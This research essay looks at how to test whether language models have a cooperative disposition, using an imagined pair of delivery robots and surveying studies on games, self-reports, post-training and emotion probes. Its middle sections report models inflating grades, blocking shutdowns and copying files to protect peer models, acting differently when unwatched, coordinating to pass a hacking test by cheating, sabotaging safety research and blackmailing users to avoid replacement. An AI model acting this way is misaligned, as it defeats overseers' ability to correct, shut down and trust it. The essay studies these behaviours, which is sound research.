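A test of whether a model would share the charger as Tolly doesn't have to repeat all of these experiments. It does need to rule out the explanations that they have exposed, and the following set is close to the minimum:

- Use at least two sets of action names, one of them neutral, and shuffle which name means cooperating and which comes first.
- Describe the players as friends, as rivals and as strangers, and include a setting far from both robots and textbooks, such as two farms that share a well.
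- Present the payoffs at three sizes, including one below 1, and show earlier rounds both as a table and as a narrative, as *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) did.
- Ask for a one-word answer in some runs and for reasoning in others.
- Run the game with no persona and no instruction to maximise points, then add each of these separately.
- Include partners that always cooperate, always defect or copy the last move, and announce the final round.
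- Change the incentives in one version so that defecting no longer pays, and ask the model which option gives its partner more.

The last item checks that the model understands the game. If its choices stay the same when the incentives really change, its cooperation in the original game was not a decision to accept a lower payoff. A claim about languages other than English also requires running the test in a second language, with a careful check that the instructions match.

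Changing one feature at a time takes fewer tests than trying every combination, but it can miss effects that occur only when features change together. Han and colleagues found that a persona's effect can reverse at a different scale, which they would have missed if they had tested the personas at only one. Reporting the results for each version separately is also important, because an average can hide differences between them. A model that cooperates 80 per cent of the time with friends, rivals and strangers alike gives much stronger evidence of a cooperative disposition than one that cooperates 100 per cent of the time with friends and 70 per cent with rivals and strangers, even though both average 80 per cent.

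## Comparing friendly words with choices that cost something

Wren's "Friends, whatever the dispatcher thinks of it" is what economists call cheap talk, a message that binds nobody and that the speaker gives up nothing to send. A selfish robot could say the same words as a devoted one. The model also gives up nothing by writing them, since a friendly line takes about as much computation as an insult of the same length.

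A choice that requires a model to give something up can be better evidence of a cooperative disposition than friendly words, because a model without that disposition has a reason to avoid it. But this is true only if the model has something to lose.

### What a model can give up

Suppose a model controls Tolly in a test that counts Tolly's deliveries. The model could stop to help Wren and accept a lower score. It could hand over something it needs for its own task, such as battery charge or, for a software agent, some of its limited tool calls. It could also disobey an instruction, for example by turning back for Wren after the dispatcher has told it to carry on.

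It is debatable whether any of these is a loss to the model, and in many economic games the loss exists only as text. In the dictator game used in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model starts with 100 points and decides how many to give a partner who has none. People in such experiments usually play for money, so they take home less if they give. A model that gives away 50 points changes a number in a conversation that is about to end. Some Claude models gave up points of this kind in the last round of Affonso's games.

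Researchers can define cost more modestly, as the loss of something the model otherwise tends to keep or pursue. They can first run the delivery test without Wren. If Tolly wastes half its charge on detours anyway, giving that half to Wren means little. If Tolly saves its charge in nearly every solo run, the gift goes against a tendency they have already observed. Developers train models by rewarding them for completing tasks and following instructions, so failing a task or breaking an instruction is more likely to be a cost than losing useless points.

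Another check is to vary how much a model must give up to help. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied five models in seven settings where models work with or on other models. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others for their own sake, whether or not those others are useful. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most, and it showed more when helping required giving up less of something else. This suggests that the size of the sacrifice affected its choices. A model that helped equally regardless of what it had to give up might not have noticed the sacrifice, or might be following a story about sacrifice.

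Opus 4.8 also showed more regard when the recipient expressed more distress. This could reflect concern for the recipient, or the model could be following the usual course of a scene in which somebody asks for help. Cassel and colleagues claim to measure only "apparent" welfare regard, because they can't easily show that consideration for the recipient caused the behaviour.

### What models predict and what their characters do

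A model can describe how a generous character would act and then play the character differently. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) measured this gap using the trust game. The first player receives $10 and may send any part of it to the second player. The amount triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. A first player who sends $6 gives the second player $18 but may get nothing back.

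Three open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Gemma 2 27B, played the first player as invented characters with attributes such as age, education, political views and personality traits. The researchers asked each model beforehand how these attributes would affect trust or the amount sent. For instance, a model might have to rank levels of the personality trait openness from most to least trusting. They then had the model play fifty characters and ranked the same groups by how much they actually sent.

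Mannekote and colleagues compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if they match and −1 if they are exactly reversed. The table gives the median over nine attributes for each of three ways of asking.

| Question to the model | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank groups by trust, without mentioning the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Rank groups by trust, after reading the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
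| Estimate the dollars each group would send | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the game did not generally help. When asked for dollar amounts, all three models ranked the levels of openness correctly but greatly exaggerated how much openness mattered. Their estimates of η², the share of the variation in transfers that openness accounts for (from 0 to 1), were off by 0.54 to 0.56.

Putting a model's own predictions into its role-play prompt sometimes made its play match them more closely. The correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. The effect isn't dependable, however. When the researchers supplied slightly altered predictions instead, their correlation with the model's play was 0.30 for the larger Llama, 0.08 for Gemma and −0.14 for the smaller Llama. Wren's declaration of friendship could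 shape its later acts in the same way as a prediction in the prompt, so an act that matches the declaration doesn't independently confirm it.

In a second experiment, each model forecast its own transfers while playing one character over as many as six rounds. The partner followed a fixed rule, returning $1, $3 or $5 each time if it had enough. The researchers averaged the absolute differences between the forecasts ŝ and the actual transfers s over R rounds:

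average error = (1/R) × Σ |ŝᵣ − sᵣ|.

For most model-partner pairs, error grew with how far ahead the forecast was. The smaller Llama was an exception with two of the partners.

These are small, old models, and the medians are rough. For example, an attribute with only two values can score only 1 or −1. Mannekote and colleagues think models that reason at length before acting might be more consistent. A large transfer in this game may also be a bet on getting more back rather than a sign of generosity. Still, the results are a good reason not to accept a model's prediction of Tolly's behavior in place of a record of it.

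### Friendly self-descriptions

A model's description of itself may be no more reliable. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave standard personality questionnaires to twelve post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models then did tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (willingness to change an answer to match a user's opinion). Psychologists have found links between such traits and behaviours in people. In the models, only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the direction expected from people, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

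The researchers also told the models to be agreeable, and checked whether the questionnaires and the behaviour would reveal which runs had this instruction. In their regression, the coefficient for self-rated agreeableness was 3.95. If agreeableness rises by one standard deviation and the other ratings stay fixed, the odds that the run had the agreeable persona are multiplied by

e^3.95 ≈ 52.

The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by about 1.03 and was not statistically significant. A persona could therefore greatly change what a model wrote about itself while leaving its sycophancy almost unchanged, although the effect on sycophancy was somewhat larger with one way of writing the persona.

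Post-trained models also rated themselves about half a standard deviation more agreeable than base models did. A chatbot that calls itself warm and cooperative may have learned mainly to describe itself that way.

None of the tasks in the study by Han, Kocielnik and colleagues required a model to give something up for a partner. Larger models' behaviour matched their self-descriptions somewhat better. The links between self-descriptions and behaviour ran in the expected direction 82 per cent of the time for Qwen3 235B, the only model clearly above chance. The study did not test reasoning models, and newer systems may match their self-descriptions more closely.

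### Playing against a supposed copy

If models felt some kinship with one another, it might show most clearly towards their own copies. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested this by telling models that they were playing against themselves. The game lasted twenty rounds. In each round, both players received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. A player who contributed C when the two contributions totalled T ended the round with

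(10 − C) + 1.6T / 2.

Each point contributed therefore lowers the contributor's total by 0.2 points and raises the partner's by 0.8. If both contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points instead of 10.

GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3 235B. The prompt either called the partner "another AI agent" or falsely gave the partner the model's own name. Some prompts also told the models to prioritize either collective welfare or their own payoff. The table shows how much average contributions changed when a model was told it was playing against itself. In the second version, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasoning.

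| Model | Both told to favour collective welfare: first version | Second version | Both told to favour themselves: first version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

(One sentence in the paper says that contributions fell when both models had selfish instructions in the first version, but the figures show that they rose.)

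The rise under selfish instructions looks like generosity towards a twin, but self-interest could produce it too. A player who expects its copy to make the same choice can replace T with 2C. Its payoff becomes

(10 − C) + 1.6C = 10 + 0.6C,

so each point contributed now earns 0.6 points instead of costing 0.2. A completely selfish model that reasoned this way should contribute everything. This does not explain why models that were told to favour collective welfare gave less to a supposed copy.

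Most of the effect disappeared with the rewording, and for Llama 4 and Qwen3 the change under selfish instructions reversed. In the first version, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes read the repeated rules as a hint, and in one game it complained about a "SEVENTH reminder" that stressed competition. Such remarks were rare, but they show that something besides the partner's name could affect play. Because neither version used real copies, the experiment measures how the models respond to a sentence in the prompt.

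Real copies can also cooperate more without recognising each other. Affonso found that most models cooperated about as much with themselves as with other models, or more, and treats the cooperation rate between copies as an upper bound. Two copies that both return cooperation can easily settle into it because they respond in the same way. Favouritism may also contribute. Cassel and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for the welfare of their own model families. A cooperative disposition towards partners in general should also appear with partners from other families.

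### Breaking instructions to keep another model running

In recent experiments, the most convincing sacrifice a model makes for another is probably disobeying an instruction. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models routine jobs, such as grading another model's work or managing the server that stored it. If the model did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. Nobody told the models to prevent the shutdown, but all eight sometimes protected the other model, for instance by grading it too generously, interfering with its shutdown or saving its files. They did so more for partners that had cooperated well in the past, but also to some extent for uncooperative ones.

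Claude Haiku 4.5 often objected openly, refusing tasks that would lead to a shutdown and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*).

The models do not seem to have broken their instructions by accident. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, also sorted the reasoning of Kimi models by whether it mentioned a conflict with the instructions. In 99 per cent of the runs in which Kimi K2.5 protected the other model, its written reasoning contained both a mention of the conflict and a justification. Another language model did the sorting, so the exact figure may be somewhat inaccurate.

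The main objection is that the scenario sets up a familiar story about loyalty. In *ИИ своих не бросает*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the software executive Roman Dushkin points to the word "peer", which can mean a colleague or an equal as well as a node in a network. Models are trained on many texts about people who refuse to harm their colleagues, and he thinks they carry this pattern over. The scenario also included a company file or stored memory that summarised the two models' past work together, with a trust score of 9.5 out of ten for a good partner and 2.1 for a bad one.

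Potter and colleagues list role-playing and patterns from training data among the possible explanations, along with an overgeneralised idea of harm and a genuine motive to preserve other models. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts never mentioned protecting a peer and did not stress the importance of the assigned goal. Google DeepMind researchers had found that language stressing the goal accounted for much of the scheming in earlier shutdown experiments. Song also said that her team does not know the cause, but that the practical need to monitor such systems is the same either way. 최 (2026) reports in *AI, 동료 살리려 거짓말·점수 조작…버클리 실험서 드러나*, a Korean newspaper article, that the researchers use "peer-preservation" to name a pattern of behaviour and do not claim that the models have feelings or motives of their own.

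Song's reply is right about safety, because a model that disables a shutdown while playing a loyal colleague has still disabled it. But the reply doesn't help us decide whether the model has a cooperative disposition, because a context can call for loyalty without an explicit instruction, just as a scenario with a snowed-in depot and a flat battery calls for a rescue.

Protection of uncooperative partners is harder to explain as loyalty to a friend. It could come from a general reluctance to cause harm, or from another familiar story in which a decent reviewer spares someone who doesn't deserve it. In the replication, four models protected a human employee facing dismissal about as much as they had protected an AI facing shutdown. This makes solidarity among machines an unlikely explanation, but a wish to help and a story about saving somebody's job both remain possible. Some models may also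 have protected a useful partner for practical reasons, since they wrote in their reasoning that the work would suffer without it.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The replication mostly found the same trend, but its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When the original researchers reran that model with the same settings, their own results changed too.

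Another experiment could keep the job, the grades and the instructions but make the scenario less dramatic. A low grade might move the other model to a cheaper server instead of ending its existence, and the file might call it "system B" and omit the trust score. If the model still graded system B too generously, a story about a doomed colleague would explain little of the behaviour.

### Whether the model thinks the situation is real

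A model might also treat the whole scenario as an exercise and Wren as fictional. Disobeying the dispatcher to save Wren may then involve very little sacrifice, and may even look like the answer the examiner wants.

This problem affects many tests of harmful behaviour. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes simulations in which leading models blackmailed users, or let them die, to avoid being shut down or replaced. In such experiments, a model's written reasoning may include a remark that the situation is real or that it looks like a test, and researchers can compare the model's behaviour in the two sets of runs. A performance for the examiner becomes a poor explanation if help that requires a sacrifice is more common in the runs with remarks that the situation is real, and a more likely one if such help is more common in the runs with remarks about a test.

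The comparison has a weakness because it sorts runs by the model's remarks rather than by the experimenter's design. A clumsy detail might make the model suspect a test and also make helping seem pointless. The model's remarks may also not reflect what drives its choice. Randomly adding or removing realistic details would be more reliable, since the two sets of runs would then differ only in those details.

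In one scenario from Potter and colleagues, models learned either that people were monitoring their work or that nobody was. Some graded another model honestly when they thought people were watching and protected it when they thought nobody was, so their behaviour depended on the consequences they expected. But a model that believed everything was a test could behave the same way by playing a character who obeys only under supervision.

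The researchers also ran the file-management scenarios in software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently saved the other model's files. This setting is less artificial, although the company and the threatened model were still invented. In the replication, smaller versions of Qwen3.5 tended to be more protective than larger ones. The replication offers two possible explanations, that smaller models may be worse at noticing a test and that safety training may work less well on them, but it tested neither.

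### Collaboration without a friendly script

Agents can also work together when nobody has described them as friends. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. The investigation found that OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had coordinated for days to make a hacking test accept cheating solutions.

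A shared goal may be enough to explain this. If every agent is trying to get its answers accepted by the same scoring program, an agent loses almost nothing by sharing a useful discovery and may get a better method in return. Wren and Tolly would likewise tell each other about a clear road if both had parcels to deliver along it. Cassel and colleagues mention the same incident and say it is unclear whether welfare regard played any part in the cooperation.

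Giving the agents conflicting goals would help separate the two explanations. If each robot has its own score, and Tolly loses a delivery whenever it tells Wren about the clear road, a shared goal no longer gives Tolly a reason to speak. If Tolly still tells Wren, even when Wren can never return the favour, that is much better evidence of a cooperative disposition than any number of messages sent while the two shared a goal.

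## Testing for preferences outside the assistant's own lines

In most experiments so far, the model acted in its own turn, either as the Assistant or in a role from the prompt. If it gave something up for a partner, that choice might reflect only the Assistant's disposition. If the model were also cooperative as the author of the whole text, it would show the same tendency in narration, other characters' lines and the user's half of a chat. A tendency that appears there is an authorial preference. Researchers have found something that looks like one, but it concerns harm rather than cooperation.

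### A coin flip in the user's message

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that breaks off in the middle. The user asks for one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means working out the chance of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, and tails means writing a program that calculates how much poison to put in a city's water supply to do the most harm. The user announces the flip, and the text stops just after "it came up".

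The next word is the user's report of a chance event, so a neutral predictor should make heads and tails about equally likely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the dice problem was among the model's most preferred tasks and the poison program was among its least preferred.

That result could reflect a bias toward the word "heads". Marks and colleagues therefore paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and wrote two prompts per pair, one with heads assigned to the preferred task and one with heads assigned to the dispreferred task, for a total of 50 prompts. They rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, which turns 88 and 1 per cent into about 99 and 1. Across the 50 prompts, the model gave the preferred outcome a substantially higher probability. The base model usually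 gave each outcome about 50 per cent, so the difference came from post-training and not from how coin flips turn out in ordinary text.

Most text outside the Assistant's turn shows no such influence. Without chat formatting, a post-trained model's completions usually look like a base model's, as when Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a cat poem as a notebook file. Marks and colleagues mention one other kind of exception, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when an unformatted document began a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax. Both exceptions involve serious harm, which developers train models heavily to avoid, so we can't tell from them whether a post-trained model would also tilt a story towards Tolly sharing its charge.

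### What could tilt the coin

Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The model itself may have taken on preferences that mirror the Assistant's, which would be authorial preferences in the full sense. It may have learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, in which case the Assistant is still the only source of the preference.

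Another, more mundane explanation may be post-training, which runs the model on a great many chats. If most users in those chats make ordinary requests, the model may simply predict that this user will eventually make one too.

The coin flip is one reason Marks and colleagues reject the idea that a post-trained model is purely a predictor, but it gives little reason to prefer one of their explanations over another.

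Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on open models. Ten harmless and ten harmful tasks made 100 pairs. Each pair appeared in four versions, which swapped the sides of the coin and the order of the tasks, for 400 prompts in all. The score was

bias = average of [P(harmless outcome) − P(harmful outcome)],

which is 0 for a fair coin and 1 if the harmless task always wins. Base models scored near zero. Among the post-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.08, Qwen 2.5 14B 0.66 and Gemma 3 27B 0.58. A score of 0.66 means that the harmless outcome got 83 per cent of the probability. Larger models generally had a larger bias, although Gemma 3 4B leaned slightly towards harm and Nguyen could not explain why.

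Nguyen used the published training versions of OLMo to see when the bias appeared. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, it stayed low while the model learned to imitate sample answers. It then jumped to about 0.40 during direct preference optimisation, a stage that makes the better of two replies more probable and the worse one less so. A related model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same stages without acquiring the bias. Its preference training compared the quality of reasoning, whereas the Instruct model's compared replies in chats. This links the bias to training in how the Assistant should behave.

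These experiments give evidence against the simpler explanation that the models just learned from training data what users tend to request. Nguyen points out that safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, so a model that learned about users from it should predict more harmful requests. That argument depends on how many such examples the training contained, so a fine-tuning result is more convincing. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained to give risky financial advice, its bias went from 0.08 to −0.17, which favours the harmful task, even though the users in that training data asked ordinary questions and only the Assistant's answers were bad. Similar training cut the bias of Qwen 2.5 14B from 0.62 to about 0.11 without reversing it.

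Nguyen also asked six models directly which task in each pair they preferred. The models always chose the harmless task, but by varying margins, and the harmful tasks rejected by the widest margins tended to bias the coin most (pooled correlation 0.62). This fits the idea that the Assistant's own preferences influence the user's turn, but a general tendency to steer text away from serious harm, whoever is speaking, would produce the same correlation.

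We can't tell from Nguyen's results whether the bias comes from the Assistant's preferences leaking into other characters or from a change in the underlying predictor. If the Assistant's preferences leaked into every character, one might expect the model to represent other characters' preferences as closer to the Assistant's. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used probes to read the preferences of six other personas and found no special pull toward the Assistant's, but the result may reflect the probes more than the characters. Nguyen suggests training models into distinct characters and checking whether the coin follows the new character's preferences. He also leaves open whether the bias would persist if the coin and the tasks belonged to third parties, as they would in a scene between Wren and Tolly.

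### A coin flip about helping

A version for cooperation could look like the following. It is a proposal, and nobody seems to have published such a test.

In one story, a delivery vehicle named Wren has run out of charge on a hill, and another, Tolly, is passing with half a battery. Under the depot's rule, a coin flip decides what Tolly does. If it lands heads, Tolly tows Wren home and misses its own last delivery. If it lands tails, Tolly drives on and finishes its round. The dispatcher flips the coin, and the text stops after "it came up". Neither outcome is dangerous, and nobody has asked the Assistant for anything.

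Half of the prompts should assign heads to the tow and half to driving on, with each outcome described first equally often. The same prompts should be given to the base model, which was trained on the same stories about kind-hearted robots but has had no post-training. Suppose, with invented figures, that the base model assigns the tow a probability of 58 per cent and the post-trained model 74 per cent. The 8 points above an even split would then reflect the base model's predictions about such stories, and post-training would account for the other 16.

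Those 16 points could still have several causes, and changing the characters would help to separate them. In one variation, Wren and Tolly are burglars, and the coin decides whether Tolly holds the ladder. A model that favours cooperation in itself would still lean towards Tolly helping, while one that favours avoiding harm would lean towards Tolly refusing. In another variation, Tolly loses far more by giving the tow than Wren gains. A model that favours the best combined result should then prefer that Tolly drive on, while a model that has only learned that friends help each other would still have Tolly give the tow.

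Experimenters should also vary the format. If the tilt toward cooperation appears in a user's message but disappears when the same words are part of a plain story outside a chat, the Assistant is more likely to be the source. If it appears in both, an experimenter could repeat the test after fine-tuning the Assistant to act selfishly in unrelated tasks. If the tilt then reversed too, that would suggest it came from the Assistant. If it didn't change, that would be better evidence of an author, separate from the Assistant, with its own preference.

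Even a large and stable tilt would only show how the model expects or prefers stories to go. A separate test would be needed to show that the model also helps when it controls Tolly and could lose a delivery.

### Cooperation before and after post-training

Researchers can also compare a model with its base version in games. Affonso found that different developers' models varied widely in how much they cooperated. He attributes this to their post-training, but that is a guess because he tested only finished models.

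*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of seven open models: the base model, a version trained to imitate sample answers, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Typically, three copies of the same version played together for 200 rounds and could see up to the last two or the last forty rounds. The game closest to Tolly's offer is a donation game, in which each of three players can give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two. The table gives average cooperation in percent when forty rounds were visible.

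| Choice that counts as cooperating | Base | After sample answers | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute to a shared pool | 58 | 38 | 37 |
| Take less from a shared resource | 65 | 31 | 23 |
| Pay so that two others benefit | 54 | 14 | 10 |
| Volunteer for a job that one player can do for all | 76 | 47 | 40 |
| Join a project that pays only if enough others join | 87 | 76 | 78 |

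The numbers mostly fall from left to right, but they should rise if post-training had given these models a cooperative disposition. This agrees with what Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found in Llama-3-8B, where instruction tuning restrained a pull towards "Cooperate" already present in the base version.

But the base models may not have been generous. In the donation game, their rate stayed between 53 and 54 per cent even as the total benefit to the others fell from 2.4 times what the donor gave up to 1.1 times. A player that mostly ignores the payoffs will look kind next to one that understands them and keeps its points. The prompts also set long-run points as the goal, so some of the fall in cooperation may reflect better obedience. Obedience can't explain all of it, since lasting cooperation would have earned the group more in several of these games.

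Showing the models forty past rounds instead of two also lowered cooperation, by about 11 points in the final versions and by 1 point in the base models. Liu and colleagues suggest a possible feedback loop, in which one copy stops cooperating after a bad round, the others see this and stop too, and none starts again. Testing only a single choice can miss this decline. When asked once, the versions with preference or reward training contributed to the shared pool about 9 points more often than the versions before them, but over 200 rounds they contributed slightly less.

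These models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters. In one lineage, a later stage of instruction tuning raised cooperation again, so post-training does not have one fixed effect. The result shows only that a model can acquire an assistant's polite manner while becoming less willing to make sacrifices for others.

### How training on a narrow task spreads

Training can change a model's behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training makes a model malicious in general, as training on unrequested insecure code did. Anthropic saw this after training Claude to cheat on coding tasks. The model then sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination.

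Training on harmless examples can also lead to misaligned answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The resulting model gave some misaligned answers, while training on popular tastes had no such effect. This fits the persona selection theory, in which the model infers a character from the answers it learns.

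Cooperation might spread in the same way. *You Only Align Once* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to cooperate in the Red-Black Game, a group exercise resembling the prisoner's dilemma. It then placed the model, with no further training, in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents compete for resources and trade in pairs. One population of 100 agents had the trained weights and another had the original ones. Both received the same prompt telling them to exploit others, but the trained agents were far more cooperative.

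This result nearly meets the definition of a cooperative disposition, because the tendency carried over to a new setting and persisted when the script encouraged the opposite behavior. But the researchers instilled the tendency deliberately, so the experiment shows that a model's weights can hold one, not whether ordinary chatbots do.

### Why asking for a behaviour can keep it from spreading

Inoculation prompting applies the finding that training a model on insecure code does not cause wider misbehaviour when the training prompts ask for insecure code. Developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

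To show the effect in a harmless case, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would pick up both habits. But when every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English, though still often in capitals. Similarly, training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the one about unpopular tastes. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention the bad behaviour gave no protection.

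Their explanation is that training changes a model only as much as its prediction errors require. If the prompt already makes Spanish likely, a Spanish answer causes little error, so training does little to change how the model behaves in general. To check this, they taught a smaller model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. A prompt that relied on this fact worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

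The explanation also predicts that stronger requests protect better. A separate paper by Wichers and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports this pattern. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the rewording that best drew out broad misalignment, out of ten, asked for role-play: "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong prompts cut emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent of answers to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

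Some of this may have a simpler cause. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* shows that any fixed sentence in the training prompts, even an arbitrary one that doesn't ask for the behaviour, can tie what the model learns to that sentence, so the behaviour fades when the sentence is gone. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, found that inoculating every example also weakened the traits they wanted to keep, and that the unwanted ones still appeared under some unrelated prompts. They got better results by leaving the request out of a small set of clean examples. Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that it only partly protects against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

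### Friendliness that somebody asked for

By the same logic, a model trained on scenes in which users ask for two devoted friends should mainly learn to write devoted friends on request. Its skill at this would be weak evidence of how it treats a partner when nobody has mentioned friendship. None of these inoculation studies used cooperation as the requested trait, so this is an inference from studies of writing in Spanish, writing in capitals and giving bad advice, and it may not fully carry over. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested a trait closer to friendliness, the habit of agreeing with users' false claims, and found that inoculated models rarely corrected such claims.

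*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that a model can adopt a character's behaviour from training on stories, even when each story is presented as something a user requested. The study fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people who give advice, each written as the Assistant's reply to a user who had asked for a story. In 100 of them, the adviser is helpful until insulted, then slips harmful advice into friendly-sounding answers. After training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of ordinary conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the benign stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of the rude conversations.

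Training also passed on characters' tastes. In another set of stories, the adviser's body language suggests a dislike of spreadsheets, although the character never says so and gives good advice about them. After another model, Kimi-K2.6, was trained on these stories, its Assistant chose spreadsheet tasks less often. The Assistant also picked up more from characters who resembled it, such as polite and helpful ones, than from dismissive ones, so it would probably pick up the habits of a considerate robot like Tolly.

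This is compatible with inoculation, even though users had asked for every one of these stories, because their requests never mentioned the sabotage or the spreadsheets. The requests explained why there was a story, but not the character's odd habit, so the model could still learn from that habit what kind of character helps people.

The same distinction applies when a user asks for a scene in which two robots become friends. The request accounts for the friendship and most of the warm talk. It doesn't specify that one robot, Tolly, will give up half its battery charge, admit to the dispatcher that the late parcels were its own fault, or turn back for a third robot that the user never mentioned. These choices could still come from the conventions of such stories, but they are the parts of the scene worth comparing with a base model's version.

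Researchers could test the distinction by fine-tuning three copies of a model on the same scenes of costly help, each with different prompts. The first copy's prompts would ask for robots who sacrifice something for each other, and the second's would ask only for a scene at a depot. The third's would add one fixed, irrelevant sentence to the plain depot request, to measure how much the habit becomes tied to any constant wording. All three copies would then play the charger game with neutral labels and no mention of friends. If the second copy shared more than before but the first did not, the explicit request would have limited the kindness to the story, unless the third copy also failed to share more, which would point to the fixed wording instead.

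## Looking at the model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for friendliness in a model's activations. They might find a direction that becomes active whenever a text is friendly, and see that it is strongly active while the model writes Tolly's offer to share its charge. This direction would be active whether the friendliness belonged to Tolly, to the Assistant telling the story or to the model as author, so its activity would not show that the model is friendly. The model has to represent how Tolly feels about Wren to continue the scene plausibly, just as it had to represent David's ambition.

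### Emotion directions taken from stories

The most detailed work on whose feelings a direction represents is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers started with 171 words for emotions. For each word, the model wrote twelve short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. In every story, a character felt that emotion.

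The researchers ran these stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The direction for an emotion e was then roughly

direction for e = average activations in stories about e − average activations across all the emotions.

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral transcripts. They could then measure how strongly any new text activated each direction.

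The directions responded to meaning, not just to emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and only the number giving the dose changed between prompts. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" direction became more active.

### The same directions for every speaker

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's emotions had separate directions in the model's internal activity. They generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and chose each speaker's emotion independently, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. They then extracted directions for each speaker's emotion, both during that speaker's lines and during the other speaker's lines.

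Claude's direction for the Assistant's sadness changed depending on who was talking, which suggests that Claude has no special way of representing the Assistant's sadness. The direction for the Assistant's sadness during the Assistant's lines closely resembled the one for the human's sadness during the human's lines. The direction for the sadness of whoever was not speaking was nearly perpendicular to these, so measuring the speaker's sadness gives almost no information about the listener's.

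The model therefore seems to have one set of directions for whoever is speaking and another for the other person in the dialogue. The pattern was the same when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", and when the Assistant told the whole dialogue as a story. In the robot scene, the same "loving" direction would probably track Tolly during Tolly's lines and Wren during Wren's.

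The same direction can be active for different characters in one transcript, so an observer cannot tell from the activity alone whose emotion it represents. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test in which Claude plays Alex, an email assistant that a company is about to replace. The "desperate" direction was active while Claude read an executive's panicked emails about his affair, and again as Alex decided to blackmail him.

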